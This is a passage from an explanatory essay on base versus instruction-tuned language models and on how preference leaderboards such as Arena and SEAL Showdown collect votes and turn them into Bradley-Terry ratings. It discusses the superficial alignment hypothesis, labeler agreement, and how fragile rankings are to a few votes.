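These percentages make the models look more alike than their outputs would, because the base model is given the tuned model's answer up to each point, and because many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are easy for any model to predict. When the base model writes the whole answer itself, a poor first token can spoil the rest. In the French example, InstructGPT began with "La grenouille" (the frog), while GPT-3 began with "Écrivez" (write), which made another writing prompt almost inevitable. But a few opening words can be enough to guide the base model. It could fluently continue an answer that opened with "Thank you for asking! The".

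Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, to give base models this push. It puts a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples before each query, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers first engage with the question, then list numbered points where suitable, and end with a summary. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 800 instructions from 1 to 5, and the table gives the helpfulness scores. The "template only" prompts contained no examples and only marked where the query ended and the answer should begin.

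| Model | Base, template only | Base, with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |

A tenfold increase in size helped the Llama 2 base model, but less than tuning or a good prompt did. With only the template, the 70B base model scored below both the tuned 7B model and the 7B base model with the URIAL prompt. The 7B base model with URIAL did not beat Vicuna, another tuned version of Llama 2 7B, which scored 4.43.

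The style of the examples made a large difference. With a few plainly written examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 3.32 for helpfulness, and its answers averaged 87 words, compared with 200 with URIAL. GPT-4 also rated its answers lower for factual accuracy, at 3.56 compared with 4.16 with URIAL. Fuller examples may have made the same model's answers more accurate, or GPT-4 may have mistaken thorough-looking answers for accurate ones. In a separate check, human judges agreed with the GPT-based verdicts in 87.8% of comparisons, but people could easily make the same mistake.

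### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with people. On this view, a base model can already write in many ways, including the way an expert gives advice, and tuning selects that one. If this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

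Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the evidence came mainly from chat, where changes in style matter a lot. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following, or multi-step reasoning. Scores kept rising as they added examples, roughly following a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to the results. If $b$ were 3, doubling the score would take eight times as many examples.

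They also used GPT-4o to sort wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in formatting came with the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

This is good evidence that a few examples aren't always enough. It's weaker evidence that tuning creates new capabilities, because a model might need thousands of examples before it can reliably use an ability it gained in pretraining. Whether that counts as learning something new depends on the definition of "capability", which the original hypothesis doesn't specify.

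Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the meaning by measuring how much information has to be added to a model to reach a given score. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ as:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

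In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, $P$ for a computer program and $P_\theta$ for that program with access to the model. The complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program whose average score on the task is at least $\delta$. The program has to contain whatever it adds to the model, which could be a prompt, a set of tuning examples or changes to the parameters. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model can do well on many tasks that would need a very long program without one.

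On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs did little better.

SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed far larger programs, around 6 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers' own post-training (the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant), SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B performed about as well with programs of 10,000 bits as with longer ones. Post-training had made strong performance much easier to reach, but it had also included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of the effect.

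Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that their definition can accommodate the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program may achieve a good score while the last few points require much more information. The definition makes the hypothesis easier to measure but harder to refute. No method can compute the shortest program, so their figures are only upper limits on its length. They decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial.

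Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Some of the statements contained negations. The probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models answered poorly when asked directly whether the statements were true. In these cases, the base models already represented the information, and post-training corrected their answers by getting them to use it.

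By contrast, post-training made models' own answers less accurate on average when Laubrock asked them whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes again separated the two kinds of text well. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the change also depended on early layers. "Superficial" is therefore a poor description of where tuning acts, even if the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining.

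Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* that examples can help even when their content is wrong. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. Without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, it solved 35.0% of the test problems, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When they first fine-tuned it on eight three-line examples, each showing a sum with a wrong total, it solved 69.3%. With eight examples that had correct totals, it solved only 60.9%, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance.

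The model can't have learned arithmetic from eight wrong sums, so they probably helped by showing it how to lay out an answer. But the reinforcement learning that followed used thousands of problems with correct answers, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the model learned new reasoning from this training or became more reliable at reasoning it could already do.

OpenAI's customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming, which are closer to LIMA's chat prompts than to maths problems. So GPT-3 probably lost mainly because it didn't use abilities it already had. That explanation would be much weaker if the customers had mostly sent maths problems.

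### When preferences and benchmark scores disagree

A model can win comparisons on a task without being good at it. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths-tuned model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24% of the time. The judge was an LLM, and people who checked the sums might have chosen differently. GPT-4o also didn't always prefer the less accurate model. On the questions that took several steps of reasoning, it preferred the more accurate model's answers 57% of the time and the other model's 20% of the time.

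Tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could do before, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Even with the pretraining term, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on French-to-English translation and on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension. It overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Using a larger $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point lowered the reward much more than the pretraining term did, and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

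Some tuning data does far more damage. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which tuning Llama 13B on machine-generated instructions lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.5 to 30.3. Tuning the same model on a collection of public language tasks lowered its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 36.9 to 2.8. The second drop is so steep that the model may have stopped answering in the form the test required.

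Large base models can outscore their tuned versions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested models from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of GSM8K math problems and the tuned version solved 91.5%. For Kimi K2, the largest model, the figures were 97.9% and 95.8%. Without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B led by almost 33 percentage points.

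Results on other tests were mixed. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, tuning raised the 3B Llama 3 model's score from 29.0% to 67.2% and the 70B model's from 52.6% to 59.8%. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base model scored higher than its tuned version in six of eight pairs. Some of these results are unreliable. Two different 3B base models have identical scores in six of MedCalc's seven categories, which suggests a mistake in the data. On Math-500, the Qwen3 14B base model scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version with one automatic checker, but only 0.8 points higher with another.

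The study's design also helped the base models. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and got credit if any was right, whereas someone using an assistant normally gets one answer. Munjal and colleagues used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models, but for the base models they used a method that starts the attempts with different likely first tokens. Base and tuned models differ most at the start of an answer, so trying several openings gets around the base model's main weakness. The study is good evidence that large base models can often reach the right answer, but a labeler who sees only one attempt may still get a worksheet instead.

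Recent base models may also have been pretrained on more examples of requests followed by answers than GPT-3 was. If so, comparing them with their tuned versions would understate how much tuning improved GPT-3's answers.

Benchmark scores can't settle whether base models benefit from instruction-like text in their training data. The base models that Munjal and colleagues tested solved at least 56.7% of GSM8K problems without worked examples. The pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, which had been through only the first stage of training, solved at most 29.6% without adaptation. More instruction-like text in later stages could produce such a gap, but so could allowing 20 attempts at each problem. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have published their training data, so researchers could count the instruction-like passages in it, then test whether models trained on fewer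 of them behave more like GPT-3.

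## How preference studies are designed

The way a study collects its votes can change which model wins. The study's designer decides where the prompts come from, who judges the answers, what to ask the judges, and whether to hide the models' names. The designer also chooses the order of the answers, how to treat ties, and whether judges see one reply or a longer conversation. The result also depends on whether the judges have any use for the answers.

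### Three ways to collect votes

In the InstructGPT study, paid contractors rated and ranked answers to other people's prompts.

Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors should choose the answer that "best fits your needs". The site draws a new pair of models after each vote, even if the visitor continues the same chat, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't affect the rankings.

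Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find labelers, collects votes inside its own chat application, as its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes. Users choose a model and talk to it for their own purposes. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, their current model and another model both answer, with their names hidden. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation continues from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer after a tie. If the other model wins, the application suggests switching to it.

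| | InstructGPT study | Arena (text) | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Customers' requests from the Playground | Whatever visitors type | Messages in users' own chats |
| Judges | About 40 paid contractors | Any visitor | Verified users, one account each |
| Judge wrote the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's task | Rate each answer from 1 to 7, then rank them all | Pick the answer that fits their needs | Pick an answer, "both good" or "both bad" |
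| Models compared | Several versions of GPT-3 | Two models, redrawn after each vote | The user's current model and an opponent |
| Ties | Encouraged for answers of similar quality | No ties in battles that interrupt a direct chat | Half a win for each model |
| Scale | 3,196 test prompts | 9,241,799 votes, 427 models (November 2026) | About 167,000 comparisons, 26 models (March 2026) |

The Arena figures come from the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November. The SEAL Showdown figure is an estimate because Scale AI listed 334,368 votes, presumably counting each comparison twice, once for each model. More votes make it easier to distinguish models with similar scores, but they don't correct for an unusual group of voters or an unusual set of prompts.

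Voters may also differ from the site's other users. Arena claims more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. Most conversations therefore produce no vote, partly because people who chat with a single model normally have nothing to vote on.

### Where the prompts come from

Scale AI compared Claude models with and without lengthy reasoning before the answer. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give those versions a consistent lead overall.

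Suppose a reasoning model wins 60% of comparisons on hard prompts and 48% on easy ones. If 10% of the prompts are hard, it wins 49.2% overall and appears slightly worse than its rival. If half are hard, it wins 54% and appears better.

The public leaderboards have different mixes of prompts. Arena (2026) classifies 3,086,586 of its text votes, about a third, under software and IT services. Coding makes up 12.4% of SEAL Showdown's prompts. The categories aren't equivalent, since a question about software may not ask for code, but skill at programming probably helps a model more on Arena.

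The mix of prompts on Arena has also changed. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these battles contain longer and harder prompts, and more coding, than its other battles. Arena began counting votes from these battles in May, so a model's score could have moved slightly without any change in the model.

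A few people or a few popular prompts can also dominate a collection. OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a limit on votes from the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Heavy users are less of a problem in SEAL Showdown, where people who made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of activity.

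### The judges and their instructions

Arena is an open website, so its voters are whoever chooses to take part. It describes them as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and it removes votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. Scale AI has more information about its users. Their median age is 31, about a third are in Asia and a quarter in North America, and 88.6% have been to college or university. Scale classified their education from their résumés. People don't usually give a résumé to a chat service, so these users may be less representative of the general public than their geographic spread suggests.

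Judges with the same tastes can still vote differently if their instructions differ. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told judges to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. A small mistake might therefore be acceptable in a useful packing list but would not be in medical advice.

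Arena lets voters decide which qualities matter most. One voter comparing two packing lists can choose the one that is easier to read, while another can choose the one with fewer mistakes. This brings the vote closer to what people would choose for themselves, but it makes the reasons for a win harder to work out.

Asking users why an answer lost helps developers see what to fix. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extended Scale's design to spoken conversations. After voting between two spoken answers, users say whether the losing model misheard them, gave an inadequate answer or sounded worse. Mishearing accounted for 51% of the complaints about one model, GPT Realtime 1.5. A developer who saw only the lost votes might have tried to improve the content of its answers instead of fixing the mishearing.

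### Hidden names, answer order and ties

If judges know which company made a model, the company's reputation can affect their votes. Arena therefore counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. Some visitors try to identify the models earlier by asking them who they are, so LMArena began using a language model to find and discard such conversations. Votes from these conversations made up less than 4% of the total.

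Labelers may be able to tell which kind of model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. In the InstructGPT study, the labeling screen identified answers only by letters, such as "Output A". But if one output answered a question and the other listed more questions, a labeler could easily guess which came from a base model. The labeler's vote still counts as evidence, since the list is less useful, but labelers who expected tuned models to be better could have acted on that expectation.

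Response speed can also be a clue. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. The voice version starts both answers only when both models are ready. It also gives the user's current model an unfamiliar voice during a comparison, because the usual voice would reveal which model it is.

An answer's position can also affect votes. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left in the battles that interrupt direct chats. In *Voice Showdown*, position had almost no effect on votes between written answers, but the spoken answer that played first had a slight advantage. The estimated effect of 0.05 in log odds would give the first answer about 51% of the votes between two equally good models.

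Randomly swapping the answers' positions stops position bias from favouring one model, but the bias still adds noise that pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 10% of voters always choose the left answer and the rest prefer model A 60% of the time, A's win rate falls to 59%. Arena instead estimates the effect of position and corrects for it when it turns votes into scores.

How a study counts ties affects the size of a lead. Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 30, and 25 are ties. A's win rate is 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties don't count. Arena drops the battles in direct chats where the user skips the vote. If people mostly skip when the answers are about equally good, the remaining votes exaggerate the difference between the models. SEAL Showdown avoids this by letting users decline a comparison only before they see the answers.

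Its "both bad" option also lets users reject two useless answers. But the ranking counts "both bad" and "both good" alike as half a win for each model, so finding out how often both models failed requires looking at the votes themselves.

### One reply or a whole conversation

SEAL Showdown often compares models in the middle of a conversation, but users vote only on the next reply. This can penalise a model that asks a question before answering, because the user may prefer another model's immediate answer even if the question would have led to a better answer later.

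Earlier messages in a conversation can also favour one model. In Arena's direct-chat battles, a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Perhaps people who had chosen that company's model already liked its style, or perhaps a reply in the same style fitted the conversation better.

Gosai and colleagues found almost no such advantage for the user's current model. They attribute this to their practice of changing the model's voice, but the result was much the same for written answers. They measured loyalty to a particular model, while Arena measured an advantage for any model from the same company, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

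The number of turns also changes what a vote measures. Over half of the comparisons in *Voice Showdown* come after the first turn. In early turns, models lose mostly because they misrecognized the user's speech. From about the eleventh turn, the content of the answer becomes a more common complaint. A study limited to opening messages would therefore mainly test speech recognition.

### A labeler's guess and a user's judgment

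Ouyang and colleagues' labelers marked 7.9% of the test prompts as having an unclear intent. This figure can't include prompts that a labeler confidently misunderstood. One of the researchers' example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A labeler can check that there are five ideas and that they sound sensible. But if the person asking is a nurse exhausted by night shifts, she would notice at once that advice to rearrange her desk is no use to her, while the labeler has no way of knowing this.

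The researchers originally asked labelers whether answers were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answers.

Arena's video leaderboards once allowed a direct comparison between prompt writers and other judges. Both could vote on the videos generated from a prompt, so LMArena published one ranking from all the votes and another from the writers' votes alone. Since March 2026, only the writer of a prompt can vote.

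*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far outsiders' impressions of a conversation differ from those of the person in it. The researchers recruited 39 crowd workers to hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. The workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the rest. The researchers sometimes told the model to match the worker's way of speaking and sometimes to use a different one.

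After about 20 messages, the workers rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the model's style was to their own, both from 1 to 5. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations as if they had been the user. The table shows how closely each rating correlated with how much the users liked the conversation. A correlation of 1 means two ratings put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

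| Correlation with the user's liking | Emotional conversations | Factual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating of similarity in style | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outsiders' rating of similarity in style | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Outsiders' own liking | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Neither of the outsiders' correlations for style was statistically significant. (In their text, Numaya and colleagues give 0.28 for factual conversations, but in their results table that number belongs to a different pair of ratings.)

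In one conversation, a user wrote fairly formally about preparing a tax return, and the model replied with "Ah" and "huh". The user's own messages then became more casual. The outsiders rated the pair's similarity 4.33 on average, while the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered having to adapt, whereas the outsiders noticed that the styles had ended up alike.

Users' ratings of style similarity and liking were highly correlated, but a similar style didn't necessarily make them like the conversation. Each user gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may rate everything about it generously. Ratings of empathy and engagingness correlated with liking just as strongly, at 0.74 and 0.80.

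The outsiders' ratings were also noisy. Their agreement was below 0.25 on every question, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even at 0.25, the noise left after averaging three ratings would reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to about 0.5, and weaker agreement would reduce it further. Noise could therefore explain much of the gap in factual conversations, though it explains a negative correlation less easily.

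For preference studies, the most relevant ratings are those of how much the outsiders themselves liked the conversations. The outsiders were told to imagine being the user, much as labelers do, but their ratings were still a poor guide to what the user had liked. These were friendly conversations with no task to complete, so an outsider would probably do better at judging a summary or a piece of code.

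Users who vote on their own conversations also have a reason to choose carefully if they need the answer. In SEAL Showdown, the winning answer becomes part of the chat, so a careless vote can make the user's conversation worse. An Arena visitor who typed a riddle to test the models loses nothing by choosing badly. But people who need an answer may also be in a hurry. *Voice Showdown* accepts a vote after three seconds of each spoken answer, and although users can judge a voice in that time, they can rarely judge advice.

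### How often labelers agree

In the InstructGPT study, the labelers who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 percentage points), and the held-out labelers agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Labelers choosing at random would agree half the time. OpenAI researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so carelessness among contractors probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

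A simple model gives a sense of what these figures mean for a single vote. Suppose that labelers share a view of which answer in each pair is better, and that each of them independently reports that view with probability $p$. Two labelers agree if both report it or if both pick the other answer, so the agreement rate $A$ is:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

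At 73% agreement, $p$ is about 0.84, so roughly one vote in six would go against the shared view. For the held-out labelers, $p$ is about 0.87. Most comparisons in the study had only one labeler. If three had voted on each pair, the majority would have matched the shared view about 93% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge, which the study's results make unlikely. If $p$ were 0.84 for every pair, even a model with the better answer to every prompt would win only 84% of the votes. The 175B InstructGPT won 85% against GPT-3. Its answers were surely not better every time, so labelers must have found these comparisons easier than average. For example, it is easier to choose between a story about a frog and a list of writing exercises than between two decent stories about a frog.

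Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so one-sided that everybody agrees, and the other 54% are toss-ups. Labelers agree on all of the one-sided pairs and half of the toss-ups, which again comes to 73%. A single vote is then completely reliable on the one-sided pairs and worthless on the toss-ups, so asking three people instead of one doesn't help. The average $p$ is 0.73. Whenever some pairs are harder than others, the average $p$ must be lower than the simple formula gives, so 0.84 is an upper limit.

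The difference affects how good the reward models look. They correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect predictor would reach 84%, and the models would have plenty of room to improve. If the pairs were a mixture of easy ones and toss-ups, the limit would be 73%, and the models would already be close to it.

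Uneven difficulty might also explain why the held-out labelers agreed more often, even though they hadn't taken the screening test. Most of the training comparisons were between answers from similar models. If the held-out labelers saw more pairings of GPT-3 with InstructGPT, their comparisons were easier to judge.

The formula also assumes that labelers share the same underlying preference. If 84% of labelers always preferred short answers and 16% always preferred long ones, two labelers picked at random would agree about 73% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake. Researchers could distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference by showing labelers the same pair again some weeks later. Labelers who had made mistakes would often change their vote, unlike those with a settled preference.

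Extra votes reduce the effect of labelers' mistakes, but when labelers have lasting differences in taste, extra votes only make it clearer which group is larger. Ouyang and colleagues point out that matching the average labeler's preferences may then be the wrong aim. For example, they suggest that if a text particularly affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

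## How votes become scores and rankings

When a study compares two models, one win rate sums up the votes. Arena's text leaderboard lists 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairs, so its nine million votes come to about 100 per pair on average. Many pairs can't have any votes, because Arena retired one of the models before it added the other. To rank all the models, Arena has to infer how two models compare from their results against others.

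### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model $i$ a score, $\theta_i$, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

$P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a voter prefers model $i$'s answer to model $j$'s. The InstructGPT reward model used the same formula but scored individual answers, whereas a leaderboard gives each model one score for all its answers.

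Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the actual votes most probable:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\max} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\, y_n \log \sigma(\theta_{a_n} - \theta_{b_n}) + (1 - y_n) \log \sigma(\theta_{b_n} - \theta_{a_n}) \Big]$$

$N$ is the number of votes, and $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the two models in vote $n$. The outcome $y_n$ is 1 if $a_n$ won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's version, which gives the same scores by counting a tie as one win and one loss and every other vote twice.

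The best-fitting scores match each model's total number of wins but can be wrong about individual matchups. Suppose each pair of models among A, B and C meets 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C only 55 times. The best-fitting scores predict that A wins 55 times against B and 60 times against C. The total of 115 wins is correct, but A actually won more often against B than against C. Because the formula gives each model only one score, it can't represent C doing unusually well against A.

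Leaderboards usually convert the scores to a scale like the one used in chess:

$$R_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i + c \qquad\text{so that}\qquad P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The constant $c$ shifts all the ratings equally, so it doesn't affect the predictions. Arena chose $c$ so that Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, scored 1,114.

For a gap of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model's predicted win rate is $1/1.56$, or 64%. Conversely, a win rate of 85% means odds of about 5.67 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of $400 \log_{10} 5.67$, or about 301 points.

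| Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 301 | 85.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On this scale, the 175B InstructGPT scored 301 points above plain GPT-3. It scored 156 points above GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which it beat 71% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the few-shot prompt added about 145 points to GPT-3's score, and GPT-3 with the prompt would beat GPT-3 without it about 70% of the time.

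Ratings also have a margin of error. In the simple case where a model faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings, and voters never declare a tie, the 95% margin after $n$ votes is about $680/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is 22 points after 1,000 votes and 7 after 10,000. Under its published policy, LMArena (2025) lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, so two newly listed models 10 points apart may well be in the wrong order.

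### What a score leaves out

A rating, like a single win rate, only measures how a model compares with other models. If every model on a leaderboard began inventing facts at the same rate, and voters penalized each one equally for it, the gaps between their ratings would not change.

Letting voters reject both answers doesn't change this if the ranking counts a rejection as a tie, as SEAL Showdown does. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each tune the same base model, then asked visitors to compare the results. The researchers also counted "both are bad" votes as ties, and these were 129 of the 1,291 votes that passed their checks.

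The formula also has no term for how much the voter cared. Suppose model A's answers are slightly better phrased on 64 of 100 prompts, but on the other 36 model A recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine while model B gives a safe one. If voters choose the better answer each time, A gets 64 votes and a lead of 100 points. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, which would help with careless votes but wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a voter can be sure that one answer is better phrased and not care much.

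A rating does not record why people voted as they did. Arena can add terms for length and formatting to the statistical model it fits to the votes, but this separates out only the effects of the features it measures.

### Votes between near-copies

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one score per model is enough. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024, and added a multiplier to the formula:

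$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(k_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)$$

They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for related ones. The estimate was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes in the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the ordinary model predicts, so a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

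Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B. Their results against the other models they both faced implied that 70B would win 60.3%.

Choice theorists have expected since the 1960s that a small difference would affect people's choices more when the options are otherwise alike. Most people choosing between two recordings of the same symphony would pick the one with slightly clearer sound. If they were choosing between one of those recordings and a jazz album, they would mostly go by whether they like jazz, and the sound quality would hardly matter. Two versions of a language model tend to write alike, so voters compare the few things that differ. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were more decisive when two models' answers had more similar wording, though this is only a correlation.

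The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted, and the 1.37 figure leaves them out. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, again without ties, it was 1.23, with an interval of 0.97 to 2.37, so those votes alone can't establish an effect.

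Correcting for this error barely changes the leaderboard. Ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no related models swapped places, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The error matters more to a lab that wants to know how often people will prefer its new version to the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes directly between the two versions would give that win rate to within 3 percentage points, and more of these votes would make the estimate more accurate. If the lab used only votes against other models, the estimate would stay about 2.5 points off however many people voted.

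Near-copies may also explain part of a discrepancy in the InstructGPT study. Labelers preferred 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time in direct comparisons, but combining InstructGPT's win rate against the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model with the SFT model's win rate against FLAN predicts 87%. OpenAI trained InstructGPT from that SFT model, so the two probably wrote alike, and InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against it may exaggerate its advantage over other models. Dividing the log-odds of that 73.4% win rate by 1.37 lowers the prediction against FLAN to 83%, which removes nearly half of the error.

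### How two votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking. Because trying every combination of votes would take too long, their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, deletes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order changes.

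Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

Both of the deleted votes were upsets, in which a GPT-4 preview lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets have a large effect on the fit. If a model's predicted win rate against a weak opponent is 95%, a win is only 0.05 more than expected, while a loss is 0.95 less, so one loss pulls the rating down 19 times as hard as one win pushes it up. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to look at the two votes, and it judged both unlike a typical user's choice.

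Other leaderboards were also sensitive to a few votes. Deleting 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader on Arena's image-understanding leaderboard, and deleting 61 of 24,469 changed it on the search leaderboard. MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is because of the expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, so the top two may have been further apart.

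The method searches for the worst case, and deleting two votes at random would almost never have changed the leader. The result mostly shows that the two GPT-4 previews were nearly tied. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder, in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that a model whose first place depends on two or three votes can't be assumed to outperform the others consistently in use. It therefore makes sense to ignore small gaps when choosing a model. Removing two votes, or even two hundred, from a set of that size wouldn't erase a gap of 301 points.

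Close races also give people a reason to cheat. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers and vote accordingly. Suggested defences include making voters log in, limiting how fast they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Careless voting can also distort a ranking. In another study cited by Huang, Shen and colleagues, replacing 10% of votes with random choices moved models by up to five places.

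### Choosing which version to submit

A developer can also improve its ranking without manipulating votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic labs. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena.

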